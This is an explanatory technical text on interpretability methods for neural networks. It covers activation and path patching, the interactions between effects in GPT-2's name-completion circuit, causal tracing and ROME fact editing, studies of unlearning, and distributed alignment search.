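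Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a hypothesis about which paths matter by giving all the other paths a different input and measuring how much the output changes. They used this method to test a well-known account of *induction heads* in a two-layer model. These heads continue "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" with "athan". In this account, one head marks each token with the token before it, and a second head uses the mark to find what followed "N" last time. These paths explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Adding more paths raised this to 73.5%, partly because one of the heads also copied earlier words that tend to recur, whether or not the preceding text matched. Path patching is a simpler case of causal scrubbing, which also tests what the important parts of a network compute.

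### What the two patches test in causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a component patch as a test of a small causal model, the chain input → Z → output, where Z stands for the patched activations. If changing Z alone has the same effect as changing the whole input, all of the input's influence on the output passes through Z, and the chain is an abstraction of the network for that pair of inputs.

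This claim is much weaker than the ones about the same–different circuit, where B1 had two values with definite meanings. In the chain, Z holds whatever the activations are, so a perfect result shows that all the relevant information passes through them, but not what they represent. A single head is also unlikely to pass the test, because the residual stream carries information around it.

A path patch is a *recursive* interchange intervention, meaning it copies a value from a run that already contains a patch. In the example, head 9.9 receives a query from a run that mixes two prompts, and possibly no single prompt would produce that query. So value maps that cover every value produced by real inputs may not cover the values a path patch produces.

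### What a component patch estimates

Let $a$ be the clean prompt and $a'$ the corrupted one. Write $Y(a,M(a'))$ for the logit difference when the network runs on the clean prompt but component $M$ takes its value from the corrupted prompt. Corrupting $M$ in a clean run then measures

$$\mathrm{NIE}=Y(a,M(a))-Y(a,M(a')),$$

the *natural indirect effect*. Restoring $M$ in a corrupted run measures

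$$\mathrm{PIE}=Y(a',M(a))-Y(a',M(a')),$$

which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the *pure indirect effect*. The names are treacherous. Judea Pearl's original definition of the natural indirect effect, from 2001, corresponds to the second formula, and later epidemiologists moved the name to the first. Below, "corrupting effect" means the first and "restoring effect" the second.

The two would be equal if a component's contribution were the same whatever the rest of the network was doing. The AND and OR circuits of Heimersheim and Nanda show how badly this can fail. Take $y=a\text{ AND }b$ or $y=a\text{ OR }b$, with both inputs at 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and patch only $a$:

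| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Output after restoring $a$ in the corrupted run | 0 | 1 |
| Restoring effect | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Output after corrupting $a$ in the clean run | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupting effect | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Corrupting effect minus restoring effect | +1 | −1 |

The last row is the *interaction*, and in general

$$\mathrm{INT}=Y(a,M(a))-Y(a',M(a))-Y(a,M(a'))+Y(a',M(a')).$$

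Subtracting the two definitions gives $\mathrm{NIE}=\mathrm{PIE}+\mathrm{INT}$. The effect of corrupting a component in a clean run therefore includes not only the component's own contribution, $\mathrm{PIE}$, but also $\mathrm{INT}$, the degree to which the rest of the network strengthens or weakens that contribution. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the two gates as special cases of $\mathrm{INT}$.

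### When the interaction is large

For inputs of 0 and 1, AND is the product $ab$, and OR is $a+b-ab$. The interaction in both comes from $ab$, the only term that combines the two inputs. The size of the interaction is the change in $a$ multiplied by the change in $b$. If the corrupted run lowers both inputs of the product from 1 to 0.9 instead of to 0, corrupting $a$ alone lowers the product by 0.1, and restoring $a$ alone raises it by 0.09. The interaction is the difference, 0.01.

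Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the same relationship for transformers. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the residual stream and the other heads in the same layer. Then

$$\mathrm{INT}=\delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B,$$

where $\bar H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output, a measure of how curved the rest of the computation is between the four runs. The interaction is zero if the component or its bypass is the same on both prompts. It is also zero if the rest of the network simply adds up their effects, as any linear function does.

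The choice of prompts therefore influences how far the two directions agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by each effect and computed the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one singular or plural word, the correlation was 0.996. On name completion, it was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. With three unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, it was only 0.15. Vig and colleagues had assumed in 2020 that there was no interaction, and the two effects were nearly equal on one of their datasets. The prompts in that dataset differ only in swapping "she" and "he", so the formula predicts a small interaction.

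These results also cast doubt on the common practice of testing interpretability methods on networks whose algorithms are known. Tracr produces such networks by compiling short programs into transformer weights. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, the interaction was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs. A method that assumes components contribute independently could therefore do well on most of these networks and still fail on a trained one.

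### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues ran into the problem before anyone had measured interactions in this circuit. They disabled all three name movers by setting their outputs to their average over three-name prompts, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching with the name movers disabled, they found that other heads had taken over. They chose the eight strongest that had no other role and named them backup name movers. The negative name movers also reduced the logit difference less than before, and head 10.7 began to increase it.

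Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this behaviour. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, which encourages robustness. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, then replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the later layers' contributions again.

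When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more, and late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, although it may still contribute in GPT-2. It is unclear why a network would learn to withstand damage that it never suffers in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks a component, which would make robustness useful during learning.

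Self-repair makes a small effect from corrupting a component poor evidence that the component is unimportant. Path patching to the logits avoids part of this problem because it holds the other heads at their original values, so they can't compensate. Wang and colleagues could therefore use it to find the name movers in the intact network, but not the full set of backups.

It also complicates the evaluation of whole circuits. With every head outside the 26 disabled, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46 from the full model. A simpler circuit without backup or negative heads had a gap of only 0.1. A less complete explanation can therefore score better on *faithfulness*, Wang and colleagues' term for keeping the output intact. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical voters, where any majority is enough to reproduce the result,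 so the remaining voters seem not to matter.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, *completeness*, which requires the circuit and the whole model to perform alike even when the same circuit heads are disabled in both. They did perform alike when the researchers disabled random sets of heads or one class at a time. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads for which the logit differences of the circuit and the model were up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism.

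### Causes that single patches miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects these failures to an old problem for the counterfactual theory of causation, which says that C causes E if E would not have happened without C. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock, or without Billy's, so on a simple reading of the theory neither rock caused it to break. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. In *preemption*, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

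Corrupting one component at a time applies the counterfactual test directly, so it has both of that test's problems. Mueller describes backup heads as a case of preemption, and researchers can find them by disabling the main heads first. Overdetermination is harder to detect because no single patch indicates where to look. Mueller recommends both removing a component's activity where it is present and injecting it where it is absent.

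Mueller argues that the omissions may not be random, which weakens the case for accepting them in exchange for a tractable method. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single patches will systematically miss those kinds. A redundant cause may still have a small measurable effect, because networks work with continuous quantities. Mueller grants that this helps, but notes that researchers usually discard effects below a threshold.

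It is less certain how often overdetermination occurs in practice. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add, so each component's share can be measured. The documented cases in 2024 were of preemption. The warning about overdetermination was therefore based on the fact that it is possible and that redundancy is common in general.

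Mueller also argues that causation does not always carry through a chain of events. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking caused the survival, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the survival. The same can happen in a network, so a search that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the output can miss components that helped produce an important intermediate quantity.

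Mueller illustrates this with Pythia-70M, a small language model that continues numbered lists. Earlier work had found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no earlier features leading to it. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the output and found a chain of earlier features, first for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences.

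### The interactions in GPT-2's circuit

Vaidyanathan, Mueller and colleagues measured both effects for every head of GPT-2 small, across 1,000 pairs of original and three-name prompts. The table shows some of the circuit's heads, with their effects in logits and their ranks among all 144 heads, from most helpful (1) to most harmful (144).

| Head | Class | Restoring effect (rank) | Corrupting effect (rank) | Interaction |
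|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 (5) | 0.54 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | 0.37 |

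Head 9.6 ranks second when its output is restored in a corrupted run and third from last when its output is corrupted in a clean run. This asymmetry resembles the OR gate's. Restoring a name mover's output adds "Mary" directly, so the effect is large. Corrupting it does little harm or even helps, because the rest of the network adjusts.

Head 5.5 resembles the AND gate. It helps locate the repeated name so that the name movers can avoid copying it. The corrupted prompt normally contains neither Mary nor John, so the name movers have neither name to copy even when this information is restored. In the clean run, both names are present and the information matters a great deal.

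Neither ranking is therefore simply right. The corrupting effect understates the name movers and some of the backups. The restoring effect is low for nearly all the heads that detect the repetition. Of the nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads, only head 5.5 is in the top 26 by restoring effect, while all nine are in the top 26 by corrupting effect.

The measurements do not support reading a negative interaction as a sign that a head is a spare copy of the name movers. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers in the intact model, and all four have negative interactions. When the name movers are corrupted, the effects of three of these heads (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) hardly change. Head 10.2 behaves more like a real backup, since its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31, but its interaction is close to zero. Head 11.2 goes from harming the task (−0.36) to helping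 it (+0.24). The label "backup name mover" covers several kinds of behaviour, and a head's overall interaction does not distinguish them.

Pairs of heads give more specific information. The *cross-interaction* of two heads is the change in one head's corrupting effect when the other is already corrupted. Its sign is the opposite of the one in the gate table. With an AND gate, corrupting $a$ has no further effect once $b$ is corrupted, so the cross-interaction is −1. With an OR gate, the output depends on $a$ only once $b$ is corrupted, so the cross-interaction is +1.

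All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a previous-token, duplicate-token or induction head were negative, as one would expect if the S-inhibition head depends on the other head. All eight pairings of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover were positive. For instance, corrupting head 8.6 halves the harm from head 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62. The S-inhibition heads evidently direct the negative name movers as well as the ordinary ones.

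### Attempts to remove the interaction

Switching to the restoring effect removes the interaction by definition, but misses most of the heads that detect repetition. Choosing more similar prompts shrinks the interaction, but can also miss heads. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, the two rankings nearly agree, but the corrupting effect then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. One of these, head 5.5, ranks second with three-name prompts.

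Another option is to patch groups of components instead of single ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of corrupting a group is the sum of the individual corrupting effects plus a cross-interaction for every pair, triple and larger subset:

$$Y(\varnothing)-Y(C)=\sum_{M\in C}\mathrm{NIE}(M)+\sum_{T\subseteq C,\ |T|\ge 2}\mathrm{xINT}(T),$$

where $Y(\varnothing)$ is the unpatched output and $Y(C)$ the output with every component in $C$ corrupted. The individual scores therefore cannot predict the group's effect. Corrupting the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help while the circuit is intact, since corrupting them costs 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they push towards the wrong name, and corrupting them raises the logit difference by 1.08.

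The effects of disabling components also don't add up in another GPT-2 task, where the model completes a phrase like "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a later year. Disabling one early MLP lowered the score by 0.37, and disabling the next lowered it by 0.52. Disabling both lowered it by 1.11, more than the sum of 0.89.

Path patching has the same problem. In the two-layer example above, changing $x_2$ alone lowers the output by 5, and changing $x_3$ alone lowers it by 8. Changing both lowers it by 9 instead of 13, because both paths feed into the same squared term. Only a search over all combinations would account for every interaction, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

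### Reporting the interaction instead

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should report interactions as information about the model. They take this view from epidemiology, where an interaction can be the main finding. One study linked alcohol to a higher risk of infection with *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in younger people and a lower risk in older ones. An average over both groups would hide this difference.

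This recommendation is easy to follow for single components, because a study that already corrupts each head in a clean run needs only one more patched run per head to compute the interaction. An interaction near zero means that the head's score does not depend on which run receives the patch. If the interaction is large, a ranking by either effect may leave out part of the mechanism.

Interpreting the value is harder. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive interactions, though one group helps the task and the other hurts it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret the pattern because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what most of the heads do, and because this circuit divides into distinct groups. They warn that other models may not divide so neatly. Averages also hide much of the variation between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the restoring effect varied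 across prompts by more than the size of its mean.

Causal abstraction handles interactions differently, because the proposed algorithm predicts them. In the same–different circuit, suppose that neither pair matches in the clean run and both match in the corrupted run. The network's output $y$ is 0 on both. Restoring the left pair's units in the corrupted run raises $y$ by 0.01, and corrupting them in the clean run also raises it by 0.01. The effect of restoring is the rise in $y$, while the effect of corrupting is the fall, so the two effects are +0.01 and −0.01. The interaction is therefore −0.02, even though the total effect is zero. It would be hard to rank components using such numbers, but the circuit correctly predicts the answer after both patches.

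The main tests of the name-completion circuit disabled the rest of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that evaluating a circuit this way amounts to an abstraction whose only intermediate variable records whether the rest of the network is disabled. The 87% figure therefore supports the claim that these 26 heads are nearly enough for the task, but it does not show whether any of them holds a list of names or removes the repeated one. The S-inhibition experiment came closest to testing this, because it changed the position and the identity of the repeated name separately and measured how the answer changed.

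## Locating facts in a language model and then editing them

To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model has to get "Seattle" from its weights, whereas in name completion the answer is in the prompt. If patching could find where the weights hold this fact, researchers might be able to edit it there, and a successful edit would seem to confirm that they had found the right location. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried both locating and editing facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

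### Causal tracing

Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching that restores clean activations in a corrupted run, with random noise in place of a second prompt. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the Space Needle prompt, and then again with noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, so the model usually stops predicting the right answer. They then restored the clean residual stream at one layer and position at a time, and recorded how much of the probability of "Seattle" this recovered.

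Across 1,000 factual prompts that the model completed correctly, the average probability of the right answer was 27.0% without noise and 8.5% with it. Restoring only the layer 15 vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. Late layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which the architecture guarantees, but the effect at the subject's last token was a new discovery.

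At that site, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Restoring a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so both figures come from restoring about ten neighbouring layers at once, and the peak reflects the effect of a band of layers.

A further experiment gives better evidence of what the MLPs do. Meng and colleagues restored a vector at the subject but held the MLPs at that position to their noised outputs. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring higher layers still did. This suggests that the early vectors identify the subject and that the MLPs turn this into facts about it, which a sweep over layers cannot show. Meng and colleagues proposed a mechanism that one could write as:

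```
properties = look_up(subject)              (middle MLPs, last subject token)
answer     = select(properties, relation)  (later attention, end of prompt)
```

They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. Some prompts did not fit the pattern. For example, the decisive token in "Windows Media Player" was "Windows".

### Rewriting one fact

To test the mechanism, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one matrix in one MLP. An MLP's second matrix, $W$, takes the neuron values $k$ and produces an output $v$. ROME treats it as a memory in which $k$ is the key and $v$ the stored value. To move the Space Needle to Paris:

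1. Average the neuron values at the last subject token over several texts that end in "Space Needle". This is the key $k_*$.
2. Use gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

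The added term is a column multiplied by a row, so it is a rank-one matrix. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ cancels the fraction and leaves $v_*$. $C$ records which keys are common in Wikipedia text, and its inverse reduces the change to the outputs for those keys. If $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_*=(1,0)$, the output for the key $(0,1)$ does not change, while the output for $(0.6,0.8)$ changes by 60% as much as the output for $k_*$. An edit to one subject can therefore partly change the outputs for subjects with similar keys.

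Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of false statements to insert. In the edited GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100% of cases and in 96.4% of rephrasings. For related subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text crediting him with the first vaccine.

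They then tried edits at different layers and tokens. Edits generalised best at the last token of the subject and around the 18th layer, close to where causal tracing had found the largest effect. They took this as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

### Tracing one fact and editing it

Those two peaks are averages over many facts. If tracing finds where a model stores a particular fact, it should help to choose the layer for editing that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters) could complete correctly. For many of these facts, the tracing peak was outside layers 4–9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT make their edits.

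For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers, restoring five MLP layers at a time, and ran a separate ROME edit at each. Edit success was the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, ROME's default, its correlation with the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. They also fitted regressions to predict edit success:

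| Information used | Variance in edit success explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These percentages are less striking than they look. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little success or failure left for tracing to predict, and the last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. The other experiments are therefore important. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with MEMIT, with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five, and with five versions of the editing problem. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", these were:

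| Editing problem | Goal |
|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" likely |
| Tracing reversal | Produce whatever the model answered under noise |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely even with noise on the subject |

Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship between tracing and edit success was clearest for fact forcing with fine-tuning, the problem most like causal tracing itself. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

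### Storage and control

The result does not show that causal tracing finds the wrong place, because an edit can change the model's answer from a layer that doesn't store the fact. Suppose three layers each add a number to a running total, and the model answers "Seattle" if the total is positive and "Paris" if it is negative. Layer 2 stores the fact and adds +4, or 0 if noise hides the subject. The other layers add 0. In a noised run, restoring layer 2's contribution recovers the answer and restoring either of the others does nothing, so tracing correctly identifies where the fact is stored. But an edit that makes any one of the layers add a further −8 for this subject brings the total to −4 and changes the answer to "Paris". The edit works equally well in all three layers, regardless of their tracing effects.

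Hase and colleagues suggest something similar for GPT-J, where an edit at one layer may override information that accumulates at others. Their result refutes the inference from "the model stores the fact here" to "this is the best place to change it". It is compatible with Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact, but it undermines the use of tracing to choose among those layers. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role of the last subject token, where ROME works better on average.

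A large tracing effect does not prove that a layer stores the fact, since the information may only be passing through. Restoring the running total after layer 3 works as well as restoring it after layer 2, although layer 3 stores nothing. The effect shows only that the restored state carries enough information to bring back some or all of the answer in that set-up.

Successful edits are weak evidence of location too. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, chosen because probes could best read truthfulness from them. A simple edit to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads usually did little. But when they optimised the edits, random sets of heads did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to fine-tuning across all heads. Optimising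 an edit to a single head was also enough for five of 24 heads chosen at random. The experiment concerns truthfulness rather than stored facts, and probing rather than patching, but it is relevant to ROME, which also optimises the vector it inserts. One explanation is that an edit can push activations along a direction that the model hardly uses on ordinary inputs.

### How the corruption and metric change the map

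The tracing map depends on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, replacing one subject with another instead of adding noise. The clear MLP peak around layer 16 nearly disappeared. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject.

Swapping subjects and adding noise should give somewhat different results, because a swap keeps whatever the two subjects have in common, while noise can remove that too. But noise may also disrupt parts of the model unrelated to the missing fact. In the name-completion task, noise on the repeated name made the name movers attend almost equally to the two names (0.26 and 0.21) instead of mainly to the correct one. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise.

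The metric affects which token appears to matter. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the subject's middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the corruption is noise and the metric is logit difference, the last token is no longer the more important one. Using probability as the metric can also make harmful components hard to detect. If corruption has already reduced the right answer's probability to 3%, restoring a harmful component can lower it by at most 3 percentage points.

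Restoring several layers at once sharpens the peak further. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, windows of three, five and ten MLP layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects, so the layers interact. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping names, measuring logit difference and restoring single layers first. They do not dismiss the results from noise, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak.

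Rephrasing the prompt also changes the layer where causal tracing peaks. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring edits, reports that causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layers 16, 12 and 20 for three wordings. If the fact is stored in a single layer, at least two of these results are wrong. The trace may instead reflect how the model retrieves the fact for a particular sentence.

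### Choosing where to edit in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use causal tracing as a rough guide. *Moir* (2026), for example, presents an editing method that uses it to choose a block of layers for each model. Its usefulness seems to vary with the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with edit success across layers in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. Two other localisation methods agreed with tracing in Dream, but edits worked well over a much wider range of layers, much as in the three-layer example.

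The most favourable evidence comes from *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), which found that edits worked better at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found a smaller benefit. Choosing layers by tracing instead of always editing the last three raised reliability only from 94.8 to 95.2, though it raised one measure of generalisation from 70.9 to 75.0. These comparisons concern which layers or positions work best overall, so they don't contradict Hase and colleagues' finding about individual facts.

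It may be unnecessary to locate each fact in an ordinary text model. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer of three models and found that one fixed layer per model usually came close to choosing the best layer for each fact. On CounterFact, GPT-2 XL scored 0.987 with the fixed layer and 1.000 with the best layer for each fact. The gap was larger on a set of biographies, 0.826 against 0.890, but the layer chosen by tracing scored only 0.689. They also proposed a way to choose the layer that takes less compute, by comparing each layer's weight gradients for the old and new answers. This usually beat tracing, which beat a random choice. Tracing therefore gives some information about where to edit, but trying edits on a small sample or using gradients is more direct.

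Location may matter more when the aim is to erase a fact. In the three-layer example, adding −8 at layer 3 changes the answer but leaves the +4 at layer 2, so anyone who undoes the edit gets "Seattle" back. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) found a similar difference in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers changed the models' answers about which sports athletes play by fine-tuning either the components chosen by causal tracing or the MLPs that seemed to look up the sport, which they identified by finding the layers where probes suddenly became able to read it. They then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes. The models recovered up to 63% of the original answers for the other half after tracing-based edits, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The tracing-based edits also left the original sport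 almost fully readable by probes in early layers.

This supports locating an intermediate step of a proposed algorithm rather than whatever has the largest effect on the output. However, the retraining test was informative on only one of their tasks. On the others, relearning was too easy or too hard regardless of which components they had edited. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, they found that effective unlearning does not require changing one particular set of parameters.

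All these studies have to infer where the knowledge is stored. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, fixed the location in advance. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, and let each group of profiles update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then scored how well each unlearning method identified the right weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored only 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses well. A simple method given the true locations scored 0.915, and fewer addresses resurfaced after further training. For phone and driver's licence numbers, though, the best existing method resisted such recovery equally well.

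Boglioni and colleagues did not run causal tracing, and no method that selects whole layers could have isolated weights scattered at random. Their result shows that knowing the true location can make erasure more durable, but not whether patching can find that location in a model that learned its facts through ordinary training.

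## A trained network whose variables lie in rotated directions

Patching a layer, a head or a set of neurons can isolate a variable only if that variable has its own components, as B1 and B2 do in the hand-built network. Training does not guarantee this. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network on the same task, deciding whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither, and then looked for the two relations inside it.

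The network has three hidden layers, each with 16 neurons in the smallest version. Each object is represented by a random vector. After 1.92 million training examples, the network answered every test question correctly, including questions about objects absent from the training data.

They first tried assigning B1 and B2 to blocks of neighbouring neurons, and kept the best assignment in each layer. In the first hidden layer this gave an IIA of 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The right neurons may not be adjacent, or there may be no right set. Trying every set soon becomes impractical, since a layer of 32 neurons has about 600 million possible sets of 16.

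### A two-neuron example

Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes AND. Its inputs are 0 or 1, and it outputs "true" if $o$ is above zero:

$$h_1=0.94\,x_1-0.34\,x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34\,x_1+0.94\,x_2,\qquad o=h_1+h_2-1.8$$

The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer rotates the plane of inputs by 20°. The value of $o$ is 0.08 for the input (1,1) and negative for the other three inputs.

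Suppose we assign the first input to $h_1$ and the second to $h_2$, then patch $h_1$ with (0,1) as the base and (1,1) as the source. The algorithm has 1 for both inputs, so it outputs "true". In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94, so $o=-0.26$ and the output is "false". The patch fails because both neurons depend on both inputs, and $h_2$ still reflects the base's $x_1=0$. This is the only failure among the 16 pairs of base and source, so the IIA is 94%. No other assignment of neurons gives a higher IIA.

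Now turn the layer back by 20°:

$$y_1=0.94\,h_1+0.34\,h_2,\qquad y_2=-0.34\,h_1+0.94\,h_2$$

These coordinates equal $x_1$ and $x_2$. Taking $y_1$ from the source and $y_2$ from the base gives (1,1). In neuron coordinates this is $h=(0.60,\,1.28)$, so $o=0.08$ and the output is "true". The patched output now matches the algorithm's on all 16 pairs. It would also match at any angle from 17° to 23°, so even a perfect IIA does not determine the directions exactly.

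### Learning the rotation

Swapping coordinates after a rotation is a *distributed interchange intervention*. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be a layer's activations on the base and the source, $R$ a rotation, and $P$ a matrix that keeps $k$ chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The layer's new value is

$$h^*=R^{-1}\big[(I-P)\,R\,h_b+P\,R\,h_s\big].$$

If the columns of a matrix $A$ are the $k$ chosen directions, the same operation is

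$$h^*=h_b+AA^{\top}(h_s-h_b),$$

which adds only the part of the difference that lies along those directions. In the example, $A$ is the single column (0.94, 0.34). Ordinary patching is the special case where each column of $A$ points along one neuron's axis. Two variables get two sets of directions at right angles to each other, and each can take its value from its own source.

In the example we could work out the rotation from the weights. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns it:

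1. Write down an algorithm, and choose a layer and the number of coordinates $k$ for each variable.
2. Start with a random rotation.
3. Draw a base and a source, and compute the algorithm's output on the base when one variable takes its value from the source.
4. Run the network on both inputs. Rotate the layer's activations, copy that variable's coordinates from source to base, rotate back, and let the later layers run.
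5. Compare the network's output probabilities with the algorithm's output, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring them closer.
6. Repeat with new pairs, then compute the IIA.

DAS changes only the rotation and keeps the network's weights and the algorithm fixed. Step 5 uses probabilities because IIA, which counts right and wrong answers, has no useful gradient. The researcher chooses the layer and $k$, and must run DAS again for each combination.

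### The equality network

The table gives the IIA for the network with 16 neurons per layer. The DAS rows use eight coordinates per variable.

| Algorithm and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations, DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left relation only, DAS | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object, DAS | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Both relations, neurons closest to a learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
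| Both relations, best block of neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the first hidden layer, the network matches the algorithm that computes both relations. Eight coordinates per relation take up the whole layer, but much smaller subspaces are almost enough. One coordinate per relation gives a score of 0.88, and two give 0.97. In the later layers the scores are close to chance, probably because the network has already combined the relations into an answer.

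The score for the left relation alone is suspiciously low. A rotation that works for both relations also works for the left one, so a score close to 1.00 was possible and gradient descent missed it. A low DAS score can therefore result from a failed search. The high scores have a different weakness, because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs.

All three algorithms in the table solve the task. One stores only the first object and computes everything else in the last step, and the chance-level scores are evidence that the network doesn't implement it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran a second search, within the left relation's coordinates, for any that held the first object's identity. This scored 0.51, so those coordinates seem to hold the relation itself rather than the objects.

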